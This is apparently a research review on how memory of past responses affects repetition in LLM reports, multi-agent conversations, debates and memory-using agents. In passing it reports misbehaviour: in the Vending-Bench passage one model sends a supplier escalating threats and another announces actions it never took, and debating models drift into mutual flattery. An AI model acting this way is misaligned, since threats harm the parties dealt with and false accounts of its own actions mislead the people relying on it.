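AI research assistants that write long reports have a similar problem with facts and arguments. *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (2025) observes that these systems often rely on a few sources and repeat their content across sections with small changes in phrasing. This can easily happen when a system writes section by section. In a report on electric cars, for example, the sections on prices and on government policy might both explain why batteries became cheaper.

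*TVIR* (2026) describes a system whose prompt for each section includes the titles, summaries and subsection structures of the earlier ones, with the stated aim of reducing redundancy. *RH-RAG* (2026) uses a smaller record, with one or two sentences about the previous section and a running summary of the whole document. A separate seven-billion-parameter model maintains both. The record is meant to keep transitions smooth and the theme consistent without filling the context window.

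A more detailed record could reduce repetition. If the record shows only that an earlier section covered costs, the model may explain battery prices again in the policy section. A list of subsections that includes "Why batteries became cheaper" gives the model a specific topic to avoid.

*WebWeaver* (2025) has its writer review the earlier sections and retrieve only the material that the outline assigns to the current one, partly to stop information from one section leaking into another. If the outline assigns each source to a single section, two sections should be less likely to make the same point. The outline would then help prevent repetition, as a record is meant to, but it is made before the model writes any of the text. Wan and Chen's frozen outlines may have a similar effect on their stories.

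Unlike most research on story generation, research on report generation includes direct measures of repetition. *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* splits a report into paragraphs and has a model score pairs of them from 0 to 4, where 4 means that they share no viewpoints, examples or expressions. *Nomad* (2026) does the same for sections. It counts a reworded conclusion as a repeat, but not a section that adds new information to an earlier one. *Nomad* samples the pairs because checking all of them in a long report would take too much computation.

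Averages over pairs can hide a lot of repetition. A 40-paragraph report has 780 pairs of paragraphs. If every paragraph has one exact duplicate, half the report is redundant, but only 20 pairs are duplicates. If those pairs score 0 and all the others score 4, the average is 3.9 out of 4. The share of paragraphs that repeat an earlier one is 50%, which is much closer to what a reader would notice.

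## Does a record of past responses keep open-ended conversations from circling?

Unlike a list of slogans or a report on electric cars, an open-ended conversation has no goal that shows what is still missing, so a record of what the participants have already covered might matter most there. The main evidence comes from closed-loop experiments by Kong and colleagues, who changed the system's memory in four ways and found little or no reliable gain in diversity.

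### Three models with nothing to do

In the standard set-up, three copies of one model write messages in random order. The prompt gives each copy a name, tells it that it is in "an infinite space with no constraints or rules" and invites it to do whatever it wants. The copies reply to messages addressed to them, so each round has about seven messages. Each copy reads the most recent rounds, plus older messages that a program retrieves from a database because they seem relevant. The memory is for recall, and the models aren't told to avoid repeating what it contains.

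Five models each completed three runs of 1,000 rounds: Microsoft's Phi-4, DeepSeek-V3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, and OpenAI's GPT-4-mini and GPT-5.6 Terra. The conversations moved away from their starting point early on and then levelled off. The average cosine distance between the last 500 rounds and the first ten was 0.192. Over those 500 rounds, the distance grew by about 0.001 per 100 rounds, which is indistinguishable from zero.

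A conversation can stay near its starting point and still cover many topics, so Kong and colleagues also measured breadth. They fitted a topic model, which groups words that tend to occur together. The effective number of topics in a ten-round block fell from 2.4 in the first 100 rounds to 1.6 in the last 100, and it fell in all 60 variants of the analysis. The Vendi score of sampled passages, another measure of diversity, fell only slightly, from 0.716 to 0.696.

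A third measure comes closer to response redundancy. It uses gzip, a common compression program, because repeated text takes up little space once compressed:

$$R_t = \frac{|W_t|}{C(H_{t-1} \,\|\, W_t) - C(H_{t-1})}$$

Here $|W_t|$ is the size of the current block, $H_{t-1}$ is the conversation before it, and $C$ is the compressed size. A 40,000-byte block scores 4 if it adds 10,000 bytes to the compressed file and 8 if it adds 5,000. Late blocks scored 4.1 higher than early ones on average. This rise probably reflects real repetition, either inside a block or from the one just before it. The longer history alone probably doesn't explain it, because gzip only finds matches within the preceding 32 kilobytes, roughly one block.

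Meanwhile, the vocabulary kept growing, but this is less of a contrast than it sounds because the total number of different words in a text can never fall. Kong and colleagues compared the runs with words drawn at random at the same overall frequencies. After 500 rounds, the conversations contained 3,572 different words on average, compared with 3,382 for the random draws. New words became rarer, falling from 4.7 per 100 in the first 200 rounds to 0.7 in the last 200.

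Phi-4's blocks, for example, fell into two groups. The distinctive words of one included "clarity", "guidance" and "relevance", and those of the other included "feedback", "engagement" and "improvement". Both sets read like an assistant's vocabulary, although there was no one to assist.

### The comparison with Reddit

Kong and colleagues compared Reddit users' discussions of six AskReddit questions with discussions of the same questions by groups of three models, using the first 20,000 tokens of each. The average distance from the opening 200 tokens was 0.507 for people and 0.367 for models, and the Vendi scores were 0.562 for people and 0.249 for models. The human discussions broadened slightly over time, while the models' narrowed slightly.

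These figures are higher than 0.192 partly because they come from much shorter passages. An embedding of ten whole rounds averages out differences that a 200-token passage would show.

The human baseline is also unusual, because an AskReddit thread contains many strangers, most of whom are answering the question and not each other. Adjusting for the number of contributors only reduced the gap in distance from 0.140 to 0.126, but there were no three-person threads to check the adjustment against.

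In a larger sample of 2,000 threads, the second Reddit comment was at a distance of 0.690 from the first, while the models' second message was at 0.283. By the 92nd message, the distances were 0.748 for Reddit and 0.458 for the models. The gap shrank because the models moved further after the second message than the Reddit threads did. This is good evidence that three copies of one model sound more alike than a large group of strangers, but weaker evidence that conversation itself makes models narrower. Three people talking for several hours would be a better comparison.

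### Ruling out other explanations

A single model reading only its own messages showed the same early movement and levelling off, so the pattern does not seem to depend on models influencing each other. Mixing three different models in one conversation did not help, and neither did replacing the models with two fine-tuned versions that refuse less.

Kong and colleagues also tested sycophancy by changing Llama-3-8B-Instruct's internal activations to make it less agreeable. The model's bias toward matching a user's opinion fell by 58%, so far that the model would not simply agree that 2 + 2 = 4, but diversity did not change significantly.

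Raising the sampling temperature did not help. Going from 0 to 2 multiplied Phi-4's vocabulary by 36, but its within-run diversity fell from 0.15 to 0.02 and its cross-run diversity from 0.45 to 0.02. At temperature 2 the models wrote fragments of several languages mixed with computer code, and passages of such text are much alike. Intermediate temperatures brought no reliable gain.

Training for diversity failed in a different way. At each step, Qwen-7B wrote six candidate messages, and the training rewarded each one by

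$$r = 0.7 \log(1 - s_{\text{recent}}) + 0.3 \log(1 - s_{\text{start}})$$

where $s_{\text{recent}}$ is its similarity to recent messages and $s_{\text{start}}$ its similarity to the first three rounds. The only protection for quality was a penalty for straying too far from the original model. One run ended in endless variants of "next step" in English and Chinese. Within-run diversity rose by 0.403 when measured from the first ten rounds, but by a statistically insignificant 0.094 when measured from the second ten. The model had jumped to a distant place and stayed there.

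Their own explanation is that the models keep copying what is already common in the conversation. They fed transcripts to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and examined 759 places where a token had earlier been followed by one dominant continuation and some rarer ones. The dominant continuation's logit was on average 3.9 higher than those of the rarer ones, which makes it about 50 times as likely, and it was the model's top choice 61% of the time. Induction heads gave more weight to earlier occurrences of the dominant continuation than to those of the rarer ones, and the strongest heads did so slightly more as the conversation went on.

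That fits the account of self-reinforcement, but any good predictor would favour a continuation that has been common so far. Kong and colleagues did not test whether switching the heads off broadened the conversations. The evidence is also about tokens, and a conversation can return to an old idea without repeating any phrase.

### Four changes to the memory

The first memory test removed the long-term store from GPT-4-mini for three runs of 200 rounds. Diversity within each run did not change significantly, but diversity across runs fell by 0.178, from a baseline of about 0.28, so separate runs became much more alike. The memory had apparently helped keep each run distinct. Without it, the runs drifted back to GPT-4-mini's default responses.

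Another test kept the store but changed which memories reached the prompt. The standard program picks the most relevant ones, so a few similar memories can fill the space round after round. The replacement works as follows:

- It reserves 45% of the space for the last four rounds, 30% for the eleven rounds before that, and 25% for anything older.
- It drops near-duplicates, and then any memory with a similarity above 0.80 to one already chosen.
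- It bars a memory for two rounds once it has appeared in two rounds running.
- It groups the remaining memories by topic, takes one from each group, and fills the leftover space with those that are relevant, recent, rarely used and unlike the ones already chosen.

The models therefore read a varied selection of their past responses, but were not instructed to avoid repeating them. Diversity within runs did not improve significantly in any of the four models. Diversity across runs fell in all four, significantly in two. In GPT-4-mini, it fell about as much as when the model had no memory. The dominant memories may have made each run distinct, and the new rule stopped them from dominating.

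Kong and colleagues adapted Avoidance Decoding for conversations generated by Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Before each message, the system collects up to six messages from the previous three rounds. For each new token, it considers between 5 and 15 likely candidates and lowers a candidate's score if it would make the new message more similar to any of the collected messages. Within-run diversity was 0.110 with the penalty and 0.144 without it, and cross-run diversity was 0.108 with the penalty and 0.214 without it.

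That comparison is confounded because the penalised system always picks the highest-scoring token, while the standard one samples at a temperature of 0.9. Some of the loss of diversity between runs could come from the missing randomness. The penalty also covered only recent rounds, so the system could repeat an idea from four rounds earlier without penalty. The old messages were still in the model's context, which could have made copying more likely.

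The last change was to instruct the models to avoid what was in the record, using one of two prompts. One included the line "MEMORY is a blacklist, not a seed" and required responses to differ from the record in at least three respects, such as topic, setting or format. The other required the models to list what their earlier messages had covered and then write about an unrelated topic from before 1900.

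The table gives the change in each diversity score against the standard set-up. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

| Change to the memory | Model | Within-run diversity | Cross-run diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term store removed | GPT-4-mini | no significant change | −0.178* |
| Redundant memories left out of the prompt | DeepSeek-V3 | +0.033 | −0.034 |
| | GPT-4-mini | −0.031 | −0.193* |
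| | GPT-5.6 Luna | +0.004 | −0.122* |
| | Phi-4 | −0.071 | −0.054 |
| Similarity to recent messages penalised | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | −0.034 | −0.106* |
| Instruction to treat memory as a blacklist | DeepSeek-V3 | +0.019 | −0.041 |
| | GPT-4-mini | +0.089 | −0.054 |
| | GPT-5.6 Luna | +0.050 | −0.047* |
| | Phi-4 | +0.058 | 0.000 |
| Instruction to pick an unrelated historical topic | DeepSeek-V3 | +0.056 | −0.010 |
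| | GPT-4-mini | −0.001 | −0.127 |
| | GPT-5.6 Luna | −0.039 | −0.076* |
| | Phi-4 | −0.010 | −0.041 |

### How much the memory tests can show

Each condition had only three runs, so the experiments could easily have missed a useful gain. The standard error for the packing rule in GPT-4-mini was 0.041, so the true effect could plausibly be about 0.08 higher or lower than the estimate, while the standard within-run score for that model was only about 0.12. In another test, moving Phi-4 to AutoGen, a different framework for running multi-agent conversations, raised its within-run diversity by 0.200. This more than doubled the score but was still not significant.

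The blacklist instruction looks better when the four models are taken together. All four within-run changes were positive, averaging +0.054 with a standard error of about 0.019. Part of that gain is probably luck, because this was the best of several alternative prompts and the historical version averaged almost no gain. Still, the gain is consistent with Zhang and colleagues' finding for short lists of answers, where models varied far more when they could see their earlier answers and were asked to give different ones. It is the result here most worth repeating with more runs.

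The evidence for the cross-run losses is stronger. For GPT-4-mini, the difference between two sets of three runs has a standard error of roughly 0.065, and the falls of 0.178 and 0.193 are nearly three times that size.

Removing the long-term store left the buffer of recent rounds in place, so the models could still read and copy what they had just written. The test therefore shows the effect of losing older memories, not of having no record.

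A bigger problem is that Kong and colleagues measured distance from the start of the conversation, which is different from repetition. Three people who spend a day working through one legal case stay close to where they began but may never make the same point twice. A conversation that changes subject with every message, on the other hand, would score as if it had hardly moved, because each ten-round block would mix about 70 subjects and the averages of such mixtures are much alike. This may be why the instruction to pick an unrelated historical topic produced no consistent gain.

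Assigning the models a task can also lower diversity scores by itself. One prompt gave them the roles of explorer, critic and "branch keeper" in a research discussion and told them to keep ideas diverse. Diversity across runs fell significantly in three of four models, by about 0.2. But every run now started from the same subject, which would make the runs more similar.

The memory tests did not report the gzip measure or count repeated phrases. *Influencing LLM Multi-Agent Dialogue via Policy-Parameterized Prompts* (2026) did look at repetition directly, and found that agents in a simulated discussion repeated themselves more when they had a memory of earlier rounds. The researchers attribute this to the agents reusing information from those rounds. Kong and colleagues' vocabulary results are compatible with that finding, since GPT-4-mini used more different words without its long-term store.

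### Debates that settle into a style

In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had two models debate a set topic, such as school uniforms or the death penalty, for 20 turns. One model had to argue for a position and the other against it, and each was given arguments for its side. The researchers ran 20 topics, first with two copies of the same model and then with pairs of different models.

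When two copies of the same model debated, the debates all began in the same region of embedding space, but by the last turn each model had its own region. The distance from one model's final responses to those of the nearest other model was 1.5 to 4.1 times the spread of its own. Each model still had its own region when the researchers removed the roles and asked for a neutral discussion, and when they repeated some debates with new random seeds.

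The regions correspond to conversational habits. Across the debates, a judge model's rating of agreement rose from 0.28 in the opening turns to 0.69 at the end, and the share of rebuttal fell from 0.16 to 0.06. GPT-4o mini and Gemini Flash Lite ended up thanking and praising each other. Claude Haiku 4.5 began to comment on the conversation, and in one debate about New Year's resolutions it said it needed to "gently interrupt this pattern", but this did not restart the argument.

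In mixed pairs, the models moved toward each other. Ko and Geiping measure how far with

$$\alpha_{A|B} = \frac{(m_{A|B} - s_A) \cdot (s_B - s_A)}{\|s_B - s_A\|^2}$$

where $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the places where each model ends up when it debates itself, and $m_{A|B}$ is where model $A$ ends up against $B$. A value of 0 means that $A$ has not moved toward its partner's usual endpoint, and 1 means that it has gone the whole way. GPT-4.1 nano averaged 0.67 and Claude Haiku only 0.27. Across 17 pairs, the two final responses were 24% closer together than the models' separate endpoints.

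Movement in other directions was only slightly larger than ordinary variation between topics would produce (0.82 against 0.75). So pairing two models mostly blends their habits, which may be why Kong and colleagues' mixed groups did not explore more widely.

Ko and Geiping also found that wording became more repetitive while meaning apparently did not. The variety of words within a response fell from turn to turn. ROUGE-L between consecutive turns rose to between 0.67 and 0.85 for the GPT, Gemini and Nemotron models, but only from about 0.13 to 0.2 for Grok and Claude. Over the same turns, the embedding similarity of consecutive responses stayed flat or fell, and the debates drifted further from their opening topic. Ko and Geiping interpret this as continued semantic diversity.

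That reading is hard to accept for the models with the highest overlap. The two thank-yous that differed in only two words scored 0.71, so these models were writing nearly the same message again. In the transcripts, GPT-4.1 nano's late turns on phones in schools were near-identical paraphrases of one paragraph about responsible students, and Nemotron repeated slogans word for word. Similarity may have stayed flat because it was already high at the start, when both sides were discussing the same narrow topic. The reading is more believable for Claude and Grok, which reused little wording.

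### Two models that remember almost nothing

In the experiment by Maiti and colleagues, most conversations became repetitive when the models had almost no record of past responses. Mistral Nemo and Llama 2 13B took turns, each receiving only the other's latest output, of at most 50 tokens. Each of the 50 conversations started from a different sentence, taken from sources such as novels, news reports and scientific papers. The researchers judged that 35 fell into repetition within 25 exchanges. Some of the other 15 jumped abruptly to lists, numbers or computer code.

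Neither model had access to anything it had written earlier, except where the other model had echoed it. Once one model had filled its 50 tokens with sentences about going to the local pharmacy and the local bank, the other had nothing else to continue, so the loop went on. Taking away the record doesn't prevent this kind of circling, because the latest output is enough to keep it going.

These were raw models with no training as chat assistants, which probably matters a great deal. Pandey and colleagues had small open models talk for ten turns, including three model families in both raw and instruction-tuned versions. When two copies of a model chatted casually, the raw Mistral 7B used 565 different words and the tuned version 2,299. For Llama 3.1 8B the figures were 621 and 1,925, and for Gemma 7B, 628 and 908. The counts aren't adjusted for length, so some of the gap could come from shorter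 responses.

The same study suggests that lacking a task does not by itself make models repetitive. Across 64 pairings, models used an average of about 1,700 different words when they chatted with no agenda, 1,160 when they competed in a negotiation and 1,060 when they worked together on a puzzle. Ten turns are too few to show whether the casual chats would have become repetitive later.

### Why the results differ

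| Study | What each model reads | Length | Result for wording | Result for meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kong and colleagues | Recent rounds and retrieved older messages | 200 to 1,000 rounds | Vocabulary keeps growing, ever more slowly | Moves early, then stays close to the start |
| Ko and Geiping | The debate so far | 20 turns | Consecutive turns overlap more and more | Similarity flat or falling, topic drifts |
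| Maiti and colleagues | The other model's last output | 25 exchanges | Verbatim or near-verbatim loops in 70% of runs | The same |

Much of the disagreement comes from timing. A ten-round block in Kong and colleagues' experiment contains about 70 messages, more than a whole debate in Ko and Geiping's. The drift that Ko and Geiping observe would be over before Kong and colleagues take their second measurement, so both results can be true of the same conversation.

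The measures of wording also differ. Kong and colleagues count every new word since the beginning of the conversation, while Ko and Geiping measure variety within a single response. A model that sends 50 near-identical compliments, each with one new adjective, would score well on the first measure and badly on the second.

The studies agree that each model's conversations move toward text characteristic of that model. Kong and colleagues trained a classifier on short conversations to recognise which of five models had written a text. It was right for 97% of the rounds in the 1,000-round conversations, and it was more accurate in the last 200 rounds than in the first 200. A memory of the conversation gives a model more of its own characteristic text to read, and the standard set-up included no instruction to write something different.

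The newer models in these studies behaved like the older ones. GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 levelled off as GPT-4-mini did, and Kong and colleagues found no sign that more capable models avoid the problem. The memory tests included neither Terra nor Sonnet 5, but they did include GPT-5.6 Luna. Its within-run diversity rose by only 0.004 with the packing rule and by 0.050 with the blacklist instruction, and neither change was significant. None of the studies includes the strongest models available at the end of 2026.

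## When does a record of past responses cause more repetition?

A record can increase repetition when a system retrieves past responses that resemble the current request, the model imitates them, and the system stores the new response. The next search then finds one more response of the same kind. This may have happened in Kong and colleagues' closed loops, but it is easier to follow in a system that handles one request at a time.

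### A retrieval loop over three rounds

Suppose a bakery uses a model to write the opening of its weekly newsletter. The system stores every opening, and before each new one it puts the two stored openings closest to the request in the prompt. The store starts with four openings, one of which describes the smell of fresh bread. Suppose the model describes the smell 30% of the time with no examples, 60% of the time if one retrieved opening does, and 90% of the time if both do. Each week's request announces a new loaf, so the search tends to retrieve openings about bread.

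| Round | Openings in the store about the smell | Retrieved openings about the smell | Chance that the new opening is too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 of 4 | 1 of 2 | 60% |
| 2 | 2 of 5 | 2 of 2 | 90% |
| 3 | 3 of 6 | 2 of 2 | 90% |

The chance that all three new openings are about the smell is 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 49%. Without the record it would be 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%. The record still holds three openings on other subjects, but none of them reach the prompt from the second round on. The loop would weaken if the requests varied more, if the system stored only some of its responses, or if the prompt told the model to avoid the retrieved openings.

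### Experience following

In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied imitation in three agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out tasks step by step. One writes code to answer clinicians' questions about patient records, one plans a car's path, and one identifies attacks in network traffic. For each new task, the agent retrieves one to four similar past tasks, along with its outputs for them, to use as examples. Most of the experiments used GPT-4o mini, on 1,200 to 2,400 tasks per agent.

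The more a new task resembled the retrieved one, the more the agent's output resembled the retrieved output. Xiong and colleagues call this the experience-following property and also found it with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. Some of the correlation is expected, since similar traffic situations call for similar driving. The researchers also compared running averages, which can rise together simply because the memory store is growing.

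Another of their experiments gives better evidence of imitation. For the driving agent, they kept the retrieved examples the same but replaced the agent's own stored paths with correct ones, and a performance gap between the two versions appeared at once. When the agent stored all its outputs, or all those an AI evaluator approved, the gap widened over the run, so errors in the store were producing more errors. When it stored only outputs close to the correct path, the gap closed after about 2,000 tasks.

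Two of the three agents did worse when they stored every output than when they used only the initial examples. The patient-records agent answered 13.0% of questions correctly instead of 16.9%, and the driving agent's success rate was 32.5% instead of 40.5%. The network agent's score hardly changed. Storing only correct outputs raised the scores to 38.9% for the patient-records agent, 50.9% for the driving agent and 63.3% for the network agent.

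These tasks have right answers, so imitating a stored answer helps whenever that answer is right. But a good newsletter opening becomes a bad one when it appears every week, so a store that held only good openings could still make the newsletter repetitive.

### One step of history or ten

Picbreeder, a website launched in 2008, let people evolve pictures by choosing favourites from a grid, which the program then varied. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) replaced the people with vision-language models, which read images as well as text. In each session, an agent starts from a published picture or a random set, chooses among 15 candidates in each of 20 generations, and publishes one picture to a shared archive. The candidates always include exact copies of the pictures it chose last, so it can keep a picture unchanged.

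The researchers varied how many earlier steps of the session the model had in its context. Each run had 2,000 sessions with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and each condition had six runs. They measured four things:

- Semantic recall is how closely the best-matching pictures in the archive fit 1,824 names of everyday things.
- Visual coverage is how widely the pictures spread in embedding space. The program picks 100 pictures far apart and finds the smallest radius at which spheres around them contain all the others.
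- Semantic coverage is the same calculation on captions that a model writes for the pictures.
- Tree balance is how evenly new pictures descend from different earlier ones.

| Earlier steps in the context | Semantic recall | Visual coverage | Semantic coverage | Tree balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.082 | 0.527 | 0.632 | 0.305 |
| One | 0.087 | 0.614 | 0.696 | 0.235 |
| Two | 0.083 | 0.583 | 0.675 | 0.339 |
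| Ten | 0.079 | 0.512 | 0.661 | 0.331 |
| All 20, plus a request for novelty | 0.083 | 0.595 | 0.697 | 0.350 |
| Random choices | 0.080 | 0.612 | 0.692 | 0.540 |
| Human archive | 0.089 | 0.681 | 0.730 | 0.363 |

Agents with no history often published duplicates. With one step of history, they had the best recall and much better coverage, but the least balanced tree. With ten steps, visual coverage fell back to about the level with no history. The drop from the one-step result was nearly five times its standard error. Several ten-step runs filled the archive with near-identical pictures of soda cans from above, which hardly appeared in any other condition.

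Earle and colleagues suggest that a longer history lets an agent reinforce its own earlier goal, and also that long prompts may overload the model. The experiment cannot separate the two explanations. The soda can pictures fit the first explanation better, because they were unusually polished and an overloaded model would more likely produce messy ones.

The ten-step agents also lacked the most useful part of the record, a sample of up to 100 pictures from the archive. Each session begins with this sample, but it has dropped out of a ten-step history by the time the agent publishes. An agent that had drawn a soda can could still see the steps that led to it, but could not check whether the archive already contained one. With all 20 steps, the sample stays in the context, and the prompt asks the agent to name the most similar published picture and explain how its own differs. Coverage recovered,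 but the experiment cannot separate the effects of the longer history, the visible archive and the request for a comparison.

In the researchers' early trials, agents could publish whenever they liked. They published minor variations of one picture in quick succession, even with the whole session in their context and an instruction not to. All the results on history length come from one model. Measured by coverage alone, random choices did as well as choices made with one step of history, because they also spread widely.

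### Agents with long histories

*Gemini 2.5* (Comanici, Bieber and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that independent developer Joel Zhang built to play Pokémon Blue with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Although the model accepts more than a million tokens, the agent tended to repeat actions from its history instead of making new plans once the context grew well beyond 100,000 tokens. The paper calls this observation anecdotal and gives no count of repeated actions.

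In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) had models run a simulated vending machine for up to 2,000 messages, ordering stock by email and setting prices. The model usually received the last 30,000 tokens of history and could also keep notes. The researchers also tested GPT-4o mini with 10,000 and 60,000 tokens, and the agents with longer histories had worse business results. This ranking is tentative because each setting had only five runs and results varied widely. The comparison did not measure repetition.

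The transcripts do contain loops. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrongly concluded that a supplier had kept its money without delivering, and it sent the supplier daily threats with deadlines that shrank from 30 days to one second. In another run, o3-mini announced that it was advancing to the next day but failed to call the tool to do so, and it made no successful tool call for about 1,300 messages. Each failed announcement then became an example for the next. One Gemini 2.0 Flash run recovered after the model reread an email about its stock. The email's date showed that the stock had arrived after the model first tried to load the machine.

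Backlund and Petersson argue that a long history cannot be the only cause of these failures. Across nine models, the day the history filled up correlated only weakly (0.167) with the day sales stopped. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its history was full. This is good evidence that a full history does not trigger the failures, but the agent's own messages may still keep a loop going once it has started.

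Counts of agent failures have the same limitation. Cemri and Pan (2025) sorted failures in 1,642 logs of multi-agent systems into 14 types. Repeated steps accounted for 15.7%, the largest share of any type they attributed to system design. Jha, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Think Locally, Explain Globally*, applied the same types to agents that diagnose faults in computer systems. With Gemini 3 Flash, repeated steps appeared in 71% of successful logs and 59% of failed ones, so repetition alone was not a sign of failure. An agent may also repeat a step because a summary dropped the earlier result, in which case it needs a better record rather than a smaller one.

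### Deleting and merging entries

Xiong and colleagues tested three ways of cleaning up a store. The first deletes entries the agent has rarely retrieved recently. The second deletes entries the agent has retrieved several times with poor results on average. The third combines the two. (Its published formula would delete only entries that meet both conditions, but the third method left the smallest stores, so the program presumably deletes entries that meet either.) The table shows the results when the agents stored only correct outputs.

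| Clean-up rule | Patient records: accuracy | Entries left | Driving: success rate | Entries left | Network attacks: accuracy | Entries left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.9% | 1,012 | 50.9% | 1,178 | 63.3% | 860 |
| Delete rarely retrieved entries | 39.0% | 302 | 50.9% | 467 | 61.8% | 148 |
| Delete entries with poor results | 42.7% | 784 | 51.8% | 846 | 67.7% | 755 |
| Both | 42.9% | 248 | 49.8% | 323 | 63.5% | 82 |

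Deleting rarely retrieved entries saves space with little loss of accuracy, but it could make a retrieval loop worse. In the bakery's memory store, this would remove the openings on other subjects and keep the ones about the smell of bread. Deleting entries with poor results could break the loop if the evaluator counted a repeated opening as a poor result, but Xiong and colleagues judged only whether outputs were correct.

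The evaluator also has to be reliable. When an AI model judged the outputs, deleting entries with poor results lowered the network agent's accuracy from 60.7% to 53.1% and the driving agent's success rate from 37.0% to 34.0%.

A system can also keep duplicates out of the store in the first place. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *CMI-Mem*, train a small model to add, update, merge or skip entries. Part of its reward is an estimate of how much a new entry says about the conversation that the store does not already contain:

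$$\text{new information} \approx \cos(\mathbf{u}, \mathbf{v})$$

Here $\mathbf{u}$ and $\mathbf{v}$ are what remains of the embeddings of the conversation and the new entry after the program removes the parts that related stored entries explain. Suppose the conversation and the new entry each have a similarity of 0.8 to a single stored entry. If their similarity to each other is 0.64, the estimate is 0, because the stored entry accounts for all of that similarity. If their similarity is 0.9, the estimate is 0.72. The training also penalises duplicate entries directly. The benchmarks test recall, reasoning across sessions and selective forgetting, so they measure whether the store is useful but not whether the system's responses become less repetitive.

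### Outcomes, cooldowns and fresh starts

Another approach is to record the result of a response, so that the model has a reason to keep or change it. *CODEMEM* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this for programming conversations. For each function the model writes, the system stores the user's instruction, the code, the change from the previous version and a short note. The model writes the note only after the user's next message, so the note can record whether the change worked.

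CodeMem then checks new code against these entries. If the code deletes something an earlier change added, or restores something an earlier change deleted, the model may be reintroducing an old mistake, so it rewrites the code with the conflicting entries in its prompt. The check ignores earlier changes made for similar instructions, since the user may be revising a request.

In 40 conversations with nine instructions each, DeepSeek-V3.2 followed 46.1% of instructions with CodeMem, 41.1% with the full history and 32.5% with Mem0, a general-purpose memory system. With CodeMem but without its check for reversals, the model followed 44.2%, or seven fewer of the 360 instructions, so most of the gain came from how CodeMem selects and stores its material.

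Jha and colleagues also store conclusions instead of transcripts. A conventional program keeps a label for each part of the computer system, such as "origin" or "symptom", and the model judges one part at a time from local evidence and the labels of neighbouring parts. If a label changes too often, the program marks that part as inconclusive so that the model can't keep reversing itself. On a measure that counts only problems solved in most runs, the design scored seven times as high as ordinary agents on average, though it differed from them in many other ways.

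A cooldown stops the system from retrieving an entry again too soon. In the bakery example, barring each opening for two weeks after use would bring the other subjects back into the prompt. There is little evidence that this works in practice. Kong and colleagues' packing rule included a cooldown, but conversations did not become reliably more diverse.

The evidence for marking entries as things to avoid is stronger for Zhang and colleagues' short lists of answers than for long conversations, where the blacklist instruction brought only small and uncertain gains.

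Restarting from a summary removes the old wording and most of the examples. The Pokémon program clears its log of actions every 100 turns, leaving a summary, and condenses the summaries every 1,000 turns. It also counts visits to each square of the map, so the model can see where it has been without seeing its past moves. The agent finished the game in 813 hours on its first attempt and 406.5 hours on its second. The developer changed the program during the first attempt, and the second used a newer version of the model, so the times don't show whether the summaries helped.

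A summary can also preserve a mistake. Comanici and colleagues report that the agent spent many hours looking for an item called tea, which exists only in later remakes of the game. When false beliefs like this entered its goals and summaries, the model could keep repeating them for a long time. Laban and colleagues' test with restated instructions gives firmer support for a fresh start. However, those instructions were accurate, while an agent has to write its own summary, which may contain errors.

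Some remedies for repetition keep the record of past responses unchanged. When Earle and colleagues replaced a quarter of the agents' choices with random ones, visual coverage rose from 0.614 to 0.638 and recall did not fall.

### Keeping a record without imitating it

Several of these results suggest that the problem is how systems use their records, not that they keep them. Picbreeder agents with no history also published duplicates. Replacing the driving agent's stored outputs with correct ones improved its performance, even though the system retrieved the same examples. Order also matters: when Jha and colleagues rearranged their agents' investigations so that steps leading from symptoms to causes came first, without adding any information, success in most runs rose by 14% to 70%, depending on the model.

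The weakness of this argument is that one can blame any failure on poor use of the record. The Pokémon and vending-machine agents kept their histories in the context, which is the ordinary way to use them, and longer histories seemed to make the agents perform worse. If most ordinary uses cause trouble, a developer has good reason to keep the record short.

A narrower claim, that stored responses cause repetition when they enter the prompt as examples, is easier to test. A system can store every response without putting any of them in the prompt. The bakery's program could give the model only the details of the new loaf, compare each draft with all the stored openings, and ask for another draft if it was too close to one of them. The model would still write about the smell of bread 30% of the time, and the program would reject those drafts, but the figure would not climb to 90%. The program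 would reject more drafts as the stored openings covered more of the model's usual ideas.
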